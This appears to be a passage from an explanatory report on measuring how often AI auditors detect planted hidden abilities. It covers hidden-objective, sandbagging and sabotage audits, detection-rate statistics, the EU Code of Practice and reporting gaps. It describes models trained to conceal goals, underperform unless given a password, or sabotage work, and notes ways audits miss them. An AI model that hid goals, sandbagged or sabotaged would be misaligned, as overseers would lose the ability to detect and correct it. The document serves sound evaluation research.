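Kaur's calculation for the expert team requires knowing that the team finds the ability in 90% of the models that have it. Someone can measure this rate by secretly giving models some abilities and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds 14 of 20 planted abilities, its estimated detection rate is 70%, but with only 20 abilities the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 46% to 88%.

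Suppose the same testers also find 35 abilities that nobody planted. If they detect 70% of unplanted abilities too, the model has about 50 of them and the testers have missed about 15. Across the interval for the detection rate, the number missed ranges from about 5 to 42.

Testers who report everything will find every planted ability, so the exercise should also include clean models, which have nothing planted in them. If the testers found 70% of planted abilities and raised false alarms in 10% of clean models, a negative report would lower the chance that the ability was there from, say, 50% to 25%.

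Researchers have run several audits like this since 2025, though in most they planted a behaviour rather than a capability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four human teams to find it. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, researchers gave the same model to AI agents and tested another agent on ten planted behaviours.

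Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of 56 versions of a Llama model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

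Two other studies included harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a "red team" prepare five models, two of which performed below their true ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A "blue team" had to say which ones were underperforming. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing for a hidden capability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using about 2,100 test conversations generated by an AI agent.

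| Audit | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| The same objective | One AI agent, then many agents with pooled findings | Found in 13% of attempts, then 42% |
| Anthropic's ten planted behaviours | An AI agent | 7 of 10 found |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models | An AI agent | 35.5% of attempts by chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
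| Taylor and colleagues' five models | A human team | 1 of 5 classified correctly, then 2 of 5 when allowed to train the models |
| Treutlein and colleagues' five models | A researcher with an AI agent | All 5 classified correctly |

### What the audits reveal about detection rates

The audits suggest that testers' detection rates vary with the behaviour and the tools they have. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, an agent with only chat found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read conversations from an automated testing tool called Petri, it found the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. A capture-recapture estimate that assumed all behaviours were equally easy to find would be badly wrong here.

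The agent's success also depended on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, its success rate was highest (51.3%) on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and lowest (22.2%) on models that had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden ability would resemble.

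The results from Taylor and colleagues' blue team show why false alarms matter. In the first round, the team flagged all three harmless models but only one of the two underperforming ones. A flag was therefore weak evidence that a model was harmless, although with five models this could easily be chance. The red team caused some of the confusion by giving models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

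Training was more useful for recovering the hidden ability than for identifying which models were hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Demonstrations from other tests did not work, so the blue team needed to train on the right task.

Testers can also lose evidence after collecting it. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the AI agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its conversations with the other two contained clear examples of sabotage, which it nearly always recorded in its notes on individual conversations. But it left these examples out of its overall summary, and they had little effect on the averages because there were many milder problems. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most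 worrying scores.

### Do planted abilities represent the ones nobody imagines?

Anthropic asks of its own audits, "Did our audit catch everything?", and acknowledges that planted behaviours may not represent those of real models. Planted behaviours may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a behaviour that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that Anthropic's agents struggled most with behaviours that were subtle or hard to bring out. A natural ability that has gone unnoticed is likely to be subtle or hard to bring out too.

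Evaluators who train a model to hide a planted ability could overestimate how much their tests miss, because that ability could be harder to find than one nobody has noticed. An unnoticed ability may not be hidden at all. For example, Claude models that recognised writers would say so if asked.

A more basic problem is that designers can plant only abilities they can conceive of, train and verify, so every planted ability has a measurement channel that somebody knows about. If nobody can detect a quarter of a model's abilities and testers find 70% of the rest, they find only 52.5% overall. Testing with planted abilities would still give an estimate of 70%, and evaluators could not use it to estimate the size of the missing quarter.

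It could, however, show how testers cope with abilities that rely on signals they cannot perceive. One team could train an audio model to tell apart recordings that differ only in ultrasound, then give the model to a second team whose equipment plays only what people can hear. The first team would have the answer key, like the colleague who numbers the cards for the colour-blind evaluator. The studies in the table planted only behaviours that people can recognise in text, so they do not test this.

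### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes such testing in its template for companies that must write a safety framework under the Code.

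The Code requires open-ended testing only as part of analysing each serious, large-scale risk that developers identify. They must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They add others after considering a broader list and any new information. For each risk, the Code calls for evaluations only in the relevant types of data. An ability that nobody connects with a listed risk might therefore never be tested. The Code doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough, although it suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

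Other provisions partly make up for this. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code sets no figure for the margin, but it could reasonably be based on detection rates from planted tests. Developers must also keep gathering information after release from sources such as user feedback and public forums, which is how people first noticed that models could recognise authors.

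### What developers and researchers disclose

To judge what a battery missed, outsiders need details of its tests and results, which public documents often omit. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from leading AI developers. Only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, and none of the documents reported how strongly the results of related prompts were correlated. The system card for Claude 2, an early example, reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out how often an individual response was harmful.

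The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures about elicitation with the Code's requirements. The details it checks for include whether evaluators adjusted token limits or gave a model several attempts. Academic papers have similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full-text papers stated when researchers tested the model, and they propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details. They also cite a developer transparency index whose average score recently fell from 58 to 40.

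It is harder to state what an evaluation did not cover, but some researchers do. Treutlein and colleagues say that their saboteur models had not been trained to hide their sabotage or recognise tests, so the audit's success does not show that it would catch models that do either.

A report can show where its tests could miss capabilities by describing each link of the measurement channel, the elicitation, and any planted tests. The entries below are for an imaginary evaluation of a language model.

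| What to state | Example | Gap that a reader could spot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | English text, all written by the evaluators or an AI model | Images, sound, other languages, texts by real strangers |
| Outputs | Written answers of up to 64,000 tokens | Tasks that need tools or longer work |
| Record | Final answers and scores | Anything in the reasoning or in actions along the way |
| Scoring | Exact match, or one AI judge for essays | Partial progress, and successes the judge cannot recognise |
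| Elicitation | Three prompts per task with reasoning on | Abilities that need a little training to bring out |
| Planted tests | 14 of 20 found, all of them behaviours in text | Detection rates for anything else |

The examples describe what the evaluators used, because evaluators cannot list every kind of test they failed to think of. Evaluators who had never heard of truesight could still report that they or an AI model wrote all the texts. A reader who knew about truesight would then know that the battery had not tested for it.
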